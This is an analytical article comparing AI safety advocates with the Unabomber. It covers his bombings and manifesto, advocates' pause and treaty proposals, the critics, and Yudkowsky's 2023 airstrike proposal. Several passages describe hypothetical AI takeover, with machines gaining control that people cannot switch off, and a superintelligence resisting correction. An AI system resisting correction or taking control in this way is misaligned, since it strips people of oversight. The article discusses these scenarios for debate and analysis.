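# Comparing AI safety advocates to the Unabomber

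## Kaczynski, AI safety advocates and their critics

Theodore Kaczynski (1942–2023), the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995, and called for a revolution against industrial society. Critics have compared AI safety advocates to him. These advocates campaign or argue publicly for reducing the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Critics have made the comparison especially since March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who is one of the best-known advocates, wrote in *Time* that states should be willing to destroy rogue data centers by airstrike.

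### The bombing campaign

Kaczynski was a mathematician who entered Harvard at 16, earned his doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1967, and taught at Berkeley for two years before resigning without explanation. From 1971 he lived near Lincoln, Montana, in a cabin without electricity or running water. His first bomb, in May 1978, injured a campus police officer at Northwestern University. Over the next 17 years he mailed or planted 15 more. Several of the early bombs went to universities and airlines, and investigators used the code name UNABOM, for "university and airline bombing", according to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008).

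Kaczynski killed three people: Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store in Sacramento, in 1985; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, in 1994; and Gilbert Murray, who ran a timber industry lobby, in 1995. The bomb that killed Murray was addressed to his predecessor. In June 1993, two bombs within two days maimed a geneticist in California and a computer scientist at Yale (Associated Press, 2023). The number of injured is usually given as 23, but the FBI gives 24, and the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Kaczynski* (2001) mentions only nine. Twelve of the 23 were passengers who breathed smoke on an American Airlines flight in 1979, after a bomb in the hold failed to explode properly. The authorities said it could have destroyed the plane if it had worked.

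How Kaczynski chose his victims matters for any comparison. The Los Angeles Times' *Retrial Rejected for Unabomber* (2001) quotes Judge Stephen Reinhardt, who described a campaign against the "industrial-technological system" and its main adherents, among whom he listed computer scientists, geneticists, behavioral psychologists and public relations executives. The FBI concluded that Kaczynski had picked names more or less at random from library research. These descriptions can both be true, because he cared about his targets' occupations and hardly at all about who they were as individuals. The people who opened the parcels included a secretary and a graduate student, neither of whom had any say over where technology was going. His own account of his motives was partly personal. In an interview after his arrest, he said he had wanted revenge since the summer of 1983, when he found a road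 cut through his favorite stretch of wild country, but he had already been building bombs for five years by then.

In June 1995 Kaczynski sent newspapers a 35,000-word essay and threatened to kill again unless one of them printed it. The New York Times reported that he would stop killing if they did, though he would not necessarily stop destroying property. The Attorney General, Janet Reno, and the director of the FBI, Louis Freeh, recommended publication, partly because they hoped a reader would recognize the author. *The Washington Post* printed the essay, soon known as the manifesto, on September 19, 1995. Kaczynski's brother David and David's wife, Linda Patrik, recognized the writing. David gave the FBI old letters, analysts matched their prose to the essay, and agents arrested Kaczynski at his cabin on April 3, 1996.

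Kaczynski pleaded guilty in January 1998, after prosecutors agreed not to seek the death penalty, and a judge gave him four consecutive life sentences plus 30 years. A psychiatrist had diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, but Kaczynski insisted that he was sane and fought his lawyers' efforts to present him as mentally ill. After a court-ordered psychiatric examination, all parties accepted that he was competent to stand trial. He died on June 10, 2023, aged 81 and ill with cancer, less than three months after Yudkowsky's article appeared. Four people familiar with the case told the Associated Press that he had killed himself.

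### The argument of the manifesto

Writing as FC (1995), in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski argued that people need to set themselves goals, work for them and reach at least some of them, mostly under their own direction. He called this the "power process" and argued that industrial society thwarts it. Production on that scale depends on the cooperation of millions, so the system has to regulate behavior closely, and each person's fate rests on decisions made far away. If a decision affects a million people, he observed, each has on average a one-millionth share in making it. In his view, neither voting nor a kinder employer does much to change this. A good part of the manifesto also attacks what Kaczynski called leftism, but few people quote that part in arguments about AI.

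He then argued that nobody can reform such a society. A small change to a long historical trend soon fades. A change large enough to last will alter everything else in ways that nobody can foresee, so reformers will never attempt it or will reverse it once the disruption begins. He also argued that people cannot keep the good technologies and drop the bad ones. His example was modern medicine, which needs chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich industrial economy. Kaczynski admitted that his principles of history were only rules of thumb with exceptions. They are weak support for the flat claim in his second paragraph that there is no way to reform the system, and everything after that claim depends on it.

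Kaczynski thought the industrial system was intolerable and could not be reformed, so he called for a revolution. He wanted it soon, because a bigger system would do more damage when it fell. Its aim was to overthrow the economic and technological basis of society rather than its governments. He wanted revolutionaries to increase the stresses within industrial society and spread an ideology with wild nature as its positive ideal. After the collapse, they were to destroy the factories and burn the technical books so that nobody could rebuild the system. The survivors would live as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters. Kaczynski expected a sudden breakdown to kill many people, since the world could no longer feed its population without advanced technology. He accepted this, writing that freedom and dignity mattered more to many people than a long life.

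On violence he took two positions. The revolution, according to FC, "may or may not make use of violence". The murders already committed he explained separately, as a form of publicity. An essay by an unknown author would have vanished among the entertainments of the mass media, and so, to make a lasting impression, "we've had to kill people". Nowhere in that explanation did he claim that killing a shopkeeper or an advertising executive would slow any technology down. (The "we" was a pose. He said later that FC stood for "Freedom Club", but nobody has found a second member.)

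### Intelligent machines in the manifesto

Kaczynski discussed AI late in the essay, in a handful of its more than 200 numbered paragraphs, as one of several possible futures for an industrial society that survives its current troubles. He asked readers to suppose that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people. Machines would then do all the work, and he considered two cases.

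In the first scenario, people let the machines make their own decisions. Kaczynski declined to guess what the machines would do, and said only that humanity would be at their mercy. He predicted that this would happen gradually, rather than through people deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decided better, and the decisions needed to keep society running would eventually become too complex for humans to make intelligently. The machines would then be in effective control, and nobody could switch them off, because people would depend on them so completely that doing so "would amount to suicide".

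In the second case, a tiny human elite stays in control and everyone else is superfluous. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would look after everyone, supply wholesome hobbies and treat the discontented, but it would need to re-engineer people to bear a life without purpose. FC wrote that these people might be happy but would not be free, and would have the status of domestic animals.

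Kaczynski's case for revolution does not depend on AI, though readers can easily miss this if they read the passage on its own as a warning about AI. He went on to suppose that AI research fails, and he disliked that future almost as much, with its growing surplus of unskilled workers and ever more training and conformity for the rest. He could think of no plausible future for industrial society that was any more palatable, and concluded that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences".

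Kaczynski's readers since then have varied widely. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, a history in an American publication on homeland security, traces his influence on what researchers and police call anti-tech extremism, meaning violence, or support for violence, motivated by hostility to technology. According to the same history, Kaczynski used "technology" to mean a whole self-perpetuating system that enslaves even the people nominally in charge of it, rather than any particular machine or device. Mail bombers in Mexico copied him and neo-Nazis treated him as a saint, but he repudiated both. He has also had admirers who never threatened anyone, including some prominent people in the technology industry.

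### AI safety advocates

The advocates' main fear is of machines that do not yet exist. Companies train AI systems on large amounts of data rather than writing out their behavior line by line, and nobody can yet reliably check what aims, if any, the training has produced. If such a system became much better than people at planning, research and persuasion, and pursued something its makers had not intended, it might resist correction and succeed. A system that powerful is usually called a superintelligence. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, an article on a 2025 public appeal, quotes the appeal's organizers as defining superintelligence by its ability to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

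Not every advocate expects extinction, and advocates have other concerns too. The organizers of the same appeal listed economic obsolescence, disempowerment, threats to national security, and losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. Kaczynski also used the words "freedom" and "dignity". But many advocates worry most about machines taking control against their makers' wishes, a possibility he set aside.

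Advocates differ widely on what should be done. Some are researchers, many of them employed by the AI companies, who work on making systems reliable and controllable and don't want to stop development. Others want laws, outside testing or limits on particular uses. Still others want development to halt, at least for a time. PauseAI (2024), an international campaign group, proposed a pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The group thought that individual countries, above all the United States, should start immediately. But it wants a treaty because it conceded that no country or company would hold back for long while its rivals carried on.

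The most widely supported demand of this kind is the 2025 appeal from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that the signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right, and described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. In the organizers' polling, 64% of respondents agreed with the appeal and 5% favored the status quo. Polls by campaigners deserve some caution, but these do show that the campaigners hope to win over the public. Kaczynski, by contrast, thought that determined minorities make history and that revolutionaries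 should not expect a majority until the final struggle.

Under one of the most detailed treaty proposals, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI system, track the specialized chips that do the computing, and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Safe existing applications would stay available.

Most of these demands apply only until some condition is met. PauseAI describes its members as mostly techno-optimists, including gadget lovers and AI developers, who found it hard to accept that AI might be an existential risk (a risk of extinction or of some equally permanent disaster). This description doesn't come from a survey, but it fits the group's proposals, which would leave almost all existing AI legal. The Future of Life Institute's announcement of the 2025 appeal, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers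 and artists call for a prohibition*, likewise expressed hope that AI tools would help to solve humanity's most pressing problems. Some versions of the condition are looser than others. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an account of the campaign's strategy, says that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless" it knows how to control them, which someone who thinks humanity will never know how could support as a permanent ban.

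### The critics

Opponents often call AI safety advocates "doomers", a mostly hostile term for people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction. The label fits some advocates much better than others, because a person can put the risk at one in twenty and still campaign hard to reduce it.

Accelerationists are the advocates' most direct opponents. They want AI developed faster and oppose most restraints on it. The best-known group calls itself "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and took shape on social media in 2022 around the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted under the name Beff Jezos. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues along similar lines. For accelerationists, delay has victims of its own, such as the patients whom a later cure does not reach, and rules made in the name of safety hand power to governments and to the largest companies. (Students of extremism use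 the same word for something else entirely, the neo-Nazi strategy of hastening society's collapse through violence.)

Other critics are researchers who doubt that extinction is a serious prospect. Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's highest honor, the Turing Award, for his work on neural networks, has long held that engineers will be able to design AI systems that stay under human control. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. Researchers in this camp may favor plenty of regulation, but they think the advocates worry about the wrong danger.

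Critics on the left, among them the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI companies are already doing through surveillance, biased decisions and their treatment of workers. They also say it benefits the companies, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. These critics are no more sympathetic to accelerationists than to doomers, and many of them would like to slow the industry down for their own reasons.

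Many critics in these camps have never mentioned Kaczynski, and some have made much the same accusations without naming him.

The table compares Kaczynski's stated position with that of a typical AI safety advocate. The advocate's position is a composite that leans toward the views of those who want to halt AI development, because they are compared to him most often.

| | Kaczynski | A typical AI safety advocate |
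|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis** | Industrial society as a whole destroys freedom and dignity, with or without AI | AI far more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly extinction |
| **Goal** | The permanent collapse of industrial society and a return to life close to nature | No superintelligence until people know how to build it safely; for some, perhaps never |
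| **Means** | Bombs to win attention for his ideas, then revolution by a committed minority | Research, open letters, lobbying, protest, laws, and a treaty that states would enforce |
| **Attitude to technology** | Rejects modern technology as a single system whose good parts nobody can keep | Welcomes most technology, including most present AI, and opposes or wants to delay one line of development |

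## The different claims made by calling someone a Unabomber

A critic who calls an AI safety advocate a Unabomber may mean that the advocate thinks about technology as Kaczynski did, that the advocate is calling for violence, that the advocate's beliefs ought to lead to violence, or that somebody who hears the advocate will turn violent. Each claim needs its own evidence. An audience can't tell from the name alone which claim the critic means, and the critic may not have decided.

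### Four claims

The shared-belief claim is that advocates hold the same view of technology, or of AI, as Kaczynski. A critic can test it by reading the manifesto and the advocates' proposals, which are all public, but it is hard to decide how much agreement is enough. Kaczynski also objected to pollution, and nobody thinks this discredits other people who oppose it. So the claim is interesting only if advocates accept the beliefs that set Kaczynski apart from other people, and it fails if they reject those beliefs.

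The endorsement claim is that advocates call for violence. To establish it, a critic needs a statement from an advocate urging violence or approving of past violence. The critic also has to say which advocates the claim covers, because a quotation from Yudkowsky doesn't show what an engineer who tests models at an AI company wants. The critic must define violence too, because every law ultimately depends on the state's willingness to use force. Few people would describe a campaign for fishing quotas as a call for violence, even though armed ships may enforce the quotas. The endorsement claim fails if the quoted statements ask only for lawful enforcement, and most of the argument over Yudkowsky's *Time* article is about whether that is all it asks for.

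The consistency argument is that believing AI will kill everyone logically commits a person to violence against the people building it, whatever that person says or does. It succeeds if the belief, together with moral principles that most people accept, leaves no good reason to refrain from violence. One good reason would refute it, perhaps that violence would fail to stop AI, or that it would be wrong even if it worked. Anyone who uses the argument to suggest that peaceful advocates don't really believe their own warnings assumes that the advocates are peaceful, which is hard to reconcile with the endorsement claim. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, has written about this argument, which a later section discusses.

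The forecast claim is that the advocates' warnings will lead some follower to attack. It is true only if someone attacks who would not have done so without the warnings. Showing that the warnings made this difference is much harder than showing that an attack happened, since attackers often have several motives, and a man already inclined to violence may go looking for a cause. A forecast with no date is also nearly impossible to refute, because an attack could still come later. Even a correct forecast would not settle whether the warnings are accurate, since a true warning about an epidemic could also drive an unstable person to violence.

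None of these claims entails any of the others. A community of pacifist farmers could agree with every word Kaczynski wrote about industrial society without calling for violence or causing any, so only the shared-belief claim would be true of them. A programmer who loves technology could publicly urge people to bomb a competitor's data center, and everyone might ignore him. Only the endorsement claim would be true of him. Someone who is cheerful about technology in general could campaign for a treaty on AI and condemn all violence, but have one reader who attacks an office anyway. Only the forecast claim would be true of her.

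The consistency argument, that people who expect AI to cause extinction should by their own beliefs resort to violence, fails if violence would not slow AI down, because even someone certain of extinction would then have no reason to use it. The argument looks much stronger if violence would work and nothing else would. Even then, every advocate might like technology, reject violence and never inspire an attack, because people often fail to do what their beliefs require.

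One claim can still be evidence for another. If advocates did call for violence, an attack by one of their followers would become more likely. Critics have to argue for that link, but they tend to run the claims together. In April 2026, after an attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the AI engineer John Alioto argued on the podcast episode *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* that Yudkowsky's words were violent rhetoric and had helped to bring the moment about. His argument combined an endorsement claim with a forecast claim. The host, Liron Shapira, a member of PauseAI, left until the end of the debate the further question of whether a high estimate of the risk implies violence at all.

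### The Pessimists Archive essay

*The Unabomber was an AI doomer, obviously* explicitly makes the shared-belief claim. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects past alarms about new technology, published it when Kaczynski died in June 2023. It thought that, in what it called a "moment of hysteria about AI", debate about the merits of his manifesto would inevitably move from the ideological fringes into the mainstream.

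The Pessimists Archive essay described Kaczynski's scenarios for AI and said they would sound very familiar to anyone following current concerns. In one, people depend on the machines; in another, a small elite controls them; in a third, AI falls short of human intelligence. The essay also singled out a version in which machines take the skilled work and people are left with service jobs, which drives some of them to drugs, gangs and crime. It said that in all of these futures people become obsolete and lose purpose and meaningful work to varying degrees.

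Kaczynski thought the displacement of workers was already under way and accelerating. In the same year, Jeremy Rifkin published *The End of Work*, which similarly predicted that automation would take all the jobs. Twenty-eight years later, the essay observed, more people had jobs than ever before. It acknowledged that many people would feel AI was different.

This is fair against Rifkin and against Kaczynski's view of the 1990s, but weaker against Kaczynski's scenarios. The number of people in work tends to rise with population, so it can reach a record while the share of people in work falls. The share would be a better test. More importantly, his main scenarios were about what would happen if machines could do everything better than people. No such machines existed between 1995 and 2023, so full employment in those years does not refute his prediction. Only the scenario in which AI falls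 short of human intelligence could be tested by then, and Kaczynski had placed all of the scenarios after "the next several decades".

Turning to policy, the essay conceded that Kaczynski may have identified some real problems but argued that "technological stasis is almost never the answer". It said he was right about pollution but wrong to oppose the progress that could relieve it, such as nuclear power. Pessimists Archive applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that over-regulation would almost certainly increase the danger of a small elite controlling powerful systems. It also argued that new ways of accrediting knowledge and hiring people, which AI could supply, would help more than a ban if the danger is upheaval in the labor market. The essay attributed the pressure for regulation to "the very AI doomerism Kaczynski amplifies".

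The comparison depends on treating restraint of one technology as a kind of stasis. Kaczynski did believe something close to that, but most advocates believe the opposite. Someone can accept that stasis is almost never the answer and still think superintelligence is one of the exceptions.

The essay's best argument is that rules only the largest companies can afford to follow may well leave AI in fewer hands. Accelerationists and some of the advocates' critics on the left share this worry, and advocates who want licenses or a treaty should answer them. But the argument doesn't depend on anything Kaczynski wrote. It also applies to only one danger, the concentration of power. If nobody can control a superintelligent machine, spreading the technology among more developers does not help and may make matters worse, because any one of them could build it. Kaczynski's first scenario was about machines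 slipping out of human control, which is the advocates' main fear. The essay recounted this scenario but answered it as though it were about jobs and purpose.

Even the title is doubtful, because Kaczynski considered extinction only one of the possible outcomes and so was not obviously a doomer in the usual sense. The title is right in a looser sense, since he expected every version of the future to be bad.

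A reader replied in the comments that the "ravings of the deranged" were negligible evidence for or against the dangers of AI, and added that a stopped clock is right twice a day. The word "deranged" goes further than the reply needs, given that a court found Kaczynski competent. The reply is sound without it, and a little probability theory shows why. Let D stand for "advanced AI is dangerous" and K for "Kaczynski condemned it". By Bayes' theorem, the odds of D after learning K are:

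odds of D given K = prior odds of D × (probability of K if D is true ÷ probability of K if D is false)

Kaczynski condemned every industrial future he could imagine, including the one in which AI research fails. He would almost certainly have condemned AI whether or not it was dangerous, so the ratio in brackets is close to one and the odds hardly change. Anyone can assess his arguments on their merits, but then it doesn't matter who made them.

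Another passage in the comments met the argument about stasis directly. Stopping all technological progress is almost never the answer, it agreed, but people could do without progress in a few exceptionally dangerous technologies, as they clearly could with nuclear weapons. If AI is very dangerous, they should pause it until safety research catches up, and carry on with fusion reactors and organ printing. A defender of the essay could answer that AI is a poor match for a bomb. It is useful in almost every field, including medicine and perhaps fusion, so a pause would slow down much else as well. That is a real cost, and its size depends on where the line falls. A ban on all machine learning would come much closer to stasis than a ban on superintelligence that leaves present systems alone. (Other readers were less careful. One wrote simply that Kaczynski was right.)

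Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) supports a broader version of the same reasoning without relying on Kaczynski. People have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilization, but it has survived, so the demand for technological apocalypses seems to exceed the supply. Palladium dated such fears to well after the start of the Industrial Revolution, and found only one rough precedent in the later nineteenth century, the worry that coal would run out. This pattern justifies some suspicion of each new alarm, but Palladium granted that readers should evaluate each prediction's reasoning apart from the trend. Past survival is also weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody would be around to record a failure. And people have so far avoided some of these dangers, nuclear war above all, which doesn't show that they were never dangerous.

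### Which beliefs advocates share with Kaczynski

Advocates and Kaczynski agree on some things. Both take seriously the possibility of machines that outdo people at everything, and both think people could lose control of them. Many advocates have in mind a different way of losing control from the gradual dependence Kaczynski described, but some worry about that too. Both also fear what a few people could do with the technology.

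None of these beliefs was unique to Kaczynski. The Pessimists Archive essay suggested that he may have borrowed his image of humans as domestic animals from Samuel Butler, who wrote against intelligent machines in 1863. The essay also used the fear of a small elite to argue against regulation. If that belief makes someone a follower of Kaczynski, then many of the people who draw the comparison are followers too.

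Kaczynski's distinctive beliefs were the ones that led to the bombs. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), a critical paper in the journal *Bioethics*, summed up his theory as two claims, that industrialization has been terrible for humanity and that people should use any means necessary, including violence, to bring back pre-industrial ways of living. Most AI safety advocates reject both claims, and they think governments can restrain a dangerous technology by law, which Kaczynski thought hopeless. He also accepted mass death as a consequence of the collapse he wanted, while the advocates' whole case rests on the idea that the deaths of billions would be the worst thing that could happen.

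Yudkowsky, the advocate critics quote most, was an enthusiast for technology before he came to his current views. Jesse Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* (2026) that Yudkowsky "defected from the optimists' camp", the people who thought superintelligence might bring an age of peace and abundance. That is an odd background for someone who is supposed to share Kaczynski's hatred of industrial society, though it doesn't prove that he has kept any of his old optimism about other technologies.

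Some opponents of AI are much closer to Kaczynski. HSToday divides the modern history of anti-tech extremism into eco-radicalism, insurrectionary anarchism and eco-fascism, and describes his legacy as a large part of what links them. AI safety is not one of the three. The Canadian researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage told elDiarioAR, in *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico* (2026), that people from many different groups and ideologies were now expressing themselves through opposition to AI. A hostile critic can therefore find opponents of AI who think as Kaczynski did. To apply the shared-belief claim to AI safety advocates, the critic would have to show that they are the same people, not just that both oppose AI.

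The claim is true if it means only that Kaczynski and the advocates both thought advanced AI might go badly wrong. It is false of most advocates if it means that they share his view of technology, because their case depends on AI and his would be the same without it.

### Citing Kaczynski with approval

Some people bring up Kaczynski because they think he had a point. The best-known example is Elon Musk. On June 10, 2023, the day Kaczynski died, Musk replied "He might not be wrong" to a Twitter post that quoted the first line of the manifesto, "The Industrial Revolution and its consequences have been a disaster for the human race" (Taylor, 2023, *‘He might not be wrong’*, *Fortune*).

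Taylor put the remark beside Musk's recent warnings that AI would hit people "like an asteroid" and might "go Terminator", and beside his signature on an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the development of powerful AI. The sentence Musk was answering is about industrial society and doesn't mention AI, and it expresses the part of Kaczynski's thought that AI safety advocates have least use for. A critic could still use the remark to portray Musk as a man who fears AI and half agrees with the Unabomber, but it did not endorse violence, and Musk can hardly have meant it as a guide to action. He ran companies that made cars, rockets and brain implants, and he had recently said that he wanted to build a competitor to ChatGPT. The remark shows little more than that one very prominent person who had warned about AI was willing to entertain Kaczynski's view of history, in four or five words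 on the day Kaczynski died.

Others have cited Kaczynski at greater length and with more reservations. About a year after his death, Blaze Media's *'Uncle Ted' Kaczynski?* reported a conversation in which Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called some of Kaczynski's warnings prescient. Hammond thought Kaczynski was wrong to believe that people could force themselves backward, and said they still had "many degrees of freedom" in how they design technology and choose their future. Danaylov (2025), in *Did the Unabomber See the Singularity Coming?*, asked whether Kaczynski was simply a murderous neo-Luddite or also one of the first to foresee the dangers of unchecked progress.

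Sympathetic writers use Kaczynski to make a warning sound more impressive, and hostile ones use him to make it sound mad or dangerous. The reader who dismissed his opinion as evidence "for or against" rejected both uses, since on that view a fear of AI shouldn't be rejected because the Unabomber shared it or adopted because he showed foresight.

### Cults, Luddites and terrorists

Critics also use several labels that sound like the Kaczynski comparison to make different accusations. Yann LeCun called the advocates "apocalyptic cults", and François Chollet, another AI researcher, said much the same, according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. LeCun complained that pessimists "just get depressed and give up". Chollet had met people so sure of dying within 10 or 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement, and he applied the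 word "cult" equally to people who expected AI to bring an age of abundance. A cult of despair might produce an attacker, but neither researcher was predicting bombings, and the main effect LeCun described was passivity. LeCun also described a small, well-funded group of radicals with influence over regulators, but he was objecting to their politics.

"Luddite" is now used in a sense far from its original one. The Luddites were skilled workers in the nineteenth century whose livelihoods were threatened by mechanization. They first sought negotiation, regulation and protection, and some of them turned to breaking machines only after these efforts repeatedly failed. A Lowy Institute article on political violence against technology quotes a description of this as "collective bargaining by riot". Their grievance was about particular machines and their own wages, whereas Kaczynski had no employer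 to bargain with and would have refused any settlement that left the factories standing. The Lowy Institute warns against blurring the line between concern about technology and violent extremism. Using "Luddite" loosely blurs that line, because it makes ordinary complaints sound violent and makes Kaczynski sound as if he had a labor dispute.

"Terrorist" is an accusation about conduct. If someone has attacked nobody, calling them a terrorist must be either a claim that they endorse violence or an insult, and it can be hard to tell which. The investor Steven Balik had called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs* (2026), Shapira asked Balik why. Balik answered that Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff", but also that he was "full of hot air more than anything". Shapira objected that they had spent the whole discussion agreeing that nobody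 was really calling for bombing. Balik replied that he would use the word if Yudkowsky was going to mention airstrikes.

### Who has used Kaczynski's name

Explicit comparisons by prominent critics are hard to find. There may be more on social media, where people delete some posts and search engines miss many others. The table classifies six datable uses of Kaczynski's name in discussions of AI and technology.

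Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that fear of the end times can lead people to do things they otherwise might not. She gave Kaczynski and the first line of his manifesto as an example. Her argument is a forecast claim, and she directed part of her criticism at executives at AI companies, whose own talk of doom alarms the public. The example is not ideal, because the line is a complaint about what the Industrial Revolution had already done, and Kaczynski was not trying to prevent the end of the world.

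elDiarioAR uses the name literally, for an Italian influencer whom police in Rome arrested in April 2026 on suspicion of planning attacks inspired by Kaczynski. He belonged to an online movement that wants a radical return to nature. The report treats him separately from the man accused of attacking Altman's home, who allegedly feared that a superpowerful AI would destroy humanity.

| Date | Who used the name | What for | Type of use |
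|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Pessimists Archive | To argue that fear of AI repeats his mistakes | Shared-belief claim, hostile |
| June 2023 | Musk, quoted by Taylor | To half agree with his opening sentence | Sympathetic |
| About 2024 | Hammond, quoted by Blaze Media | To credit his foresight and reject his remedy | Sympathetic, with reservations |
| June 2025 | Danaylov | To ask whether he foresaw the dangers of technology | Ambivalent |
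| June 2026 | elDiarioAR | To describe the alleged inspiration of a suspect | Literal, and not about AI safety advocates |
| July 2026 | Abrams, in Tech Policy Press | To illustrate what apocalyptic fear can do | Forecast claim |

Only the Pessimists Archive essay uses the name to attack the advocates' beliefs. The leading accelerationists have made similar accusations in different words. In October 2023 Andreessen published a manifesto. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes a passage describing a six-decade campaign "against technology and against life", whose names include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "de-growth". This is close to the shared-belief claim, because it treats worry about AI as one more form of hostility to technology in general, but it does not mention Kaczynski. More recently, Andreessen called AI doomerism "a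 Berkeley lifestyle grift", and Verdon described the advocates' training of video makers as "evil". Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* quotes both remarks. The grift accusation differs from the Unabomber comparison because it implies insincerity, and Kaczynski plainly meant what he wrote.

Writers who accuse the advocates of violence also tend to do it directly. Vivek Haldar wrote in *AI doomers will doom us* that doomers "want to start blowing up stuff", which is an endorsement claim based on Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes. After the attack on Altman's home, The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* (2026) said the movement had "spawned a new wave of political violence", which is a forecast claim put in the past tense. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) went further and said "the AI doomers" had begun attacking offices and executives, attributing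 one suspect's alleged acts to everyone who shared his fears.

By the autumn of 2026, critics who wanted to discredit the advocates by association could more easily link them to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the field, than to Kaczynski. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, a newsletter sympathetic to the advocates, described a wave of personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety and said that effective altruism was still the main target.

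## Whether the 2023 airstrike proposal was a call for terrorism

People who accuse AI safety advocates of calling for violence usually have in mind one sentence from Yudkowsky's March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The article responded to an open letter, signed by Musk but not by Yudkowsky, that called for a six-month halt. Yudkowsky called the halt better than nothing but far too little. He expected that building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth, and he thought that learning to do it safely could easily take 30 years.

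### What Yudkowsky proposed

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful AI systems, with no exemption for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (specialized AI chips), cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold and immediately make multinational agreements to keep the work from moving abroad.

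He then wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should be less afraid of a shooting war than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the next paragraph, he asked diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He added that allied nuclear powers should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was needed to reduce the risk of large training runs.

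Only governments act in this passage. Yudkowsky asked private citizens, by implication, only to support the policy. The strike is also conditional, since it would happen only if states had made an agreement and a country built a cluster anyway. But the wording is harsher than some of his defenders acknowledge. "A country outside the agreement" most naturally includes one that never joined, so the proposal wasn't limited to punishing signatories that cheated. He also didn't mention trying to persuade the country to stop first, which he spelled out only in later versions.

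He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. In a note he added two days later, he called it a horrible last resort and said he had spent 20 years trying to create other options.

### How it became "bomb the data centers"

Some early reports kept the conditions in Yudkowsky's proposal. Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* took its headline from his words and reported that he thought "we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers". It gave readers in the data center industry a fairly accurate summary.

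Futurism quoted the passage at length, including the part about a country outside the agreement, but told readers that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he hadn't used. The headline, preserved in the Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*, was even less accurate, presenting the bombing as a way "to Stop Rise of AI". On the blog of the Italian comedian and politician Beppe Grillo, Riccio wrote that an expert now believed bombing data centers was the only way to stop AI. By then the retelling had reversed Yudkowsky's plan, which was to stop AI with a moratorium and controls on chips, and to use airstrikes if someone defied them.

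Other writers concentrated on the nuclear sentences. The headline of Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is closer to the text than "bomb the data centers", because Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. It misleads mainly because it omits the extinction he wanted to prevent. Many people would prefer a nuclear war with survivors to the death of everyone, but would still think it mad to prefer one to AI that was merely more capable.

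The most influential hostile version may be by Mike Solana, who runs the technology newsletter Pirate Wires. In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, he summarized the proposal as airstrikes on any country that tries to build new GPU clusters, including nuclear powers, and complained that industry leaders had given "calls for real-world violence" a pass. He did not name Kaczynski. He quoted the disputed sentences accurately and repeated the words "ROGUE DATACENTER" in capitals, as if quoting them were enough to condemn them. His summary leaves out the international agreement, but it is roughly right about which countries were under threat, since the moratorium was supposed to cover the whole world.

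Yudkowsky was still objecting three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay he wrote after the attack on Sam Altman's home. He said that critics had fabricated a quotation about "bombing datacenters" and another about "nuking" them. *Time* had given him one day to write the article, but he thought he had phrased the part about airstrikes with care. When he challenged people over the misquotation, they told him the difference was unimportant, and he answered that it must be important if they thought it worth lying about.

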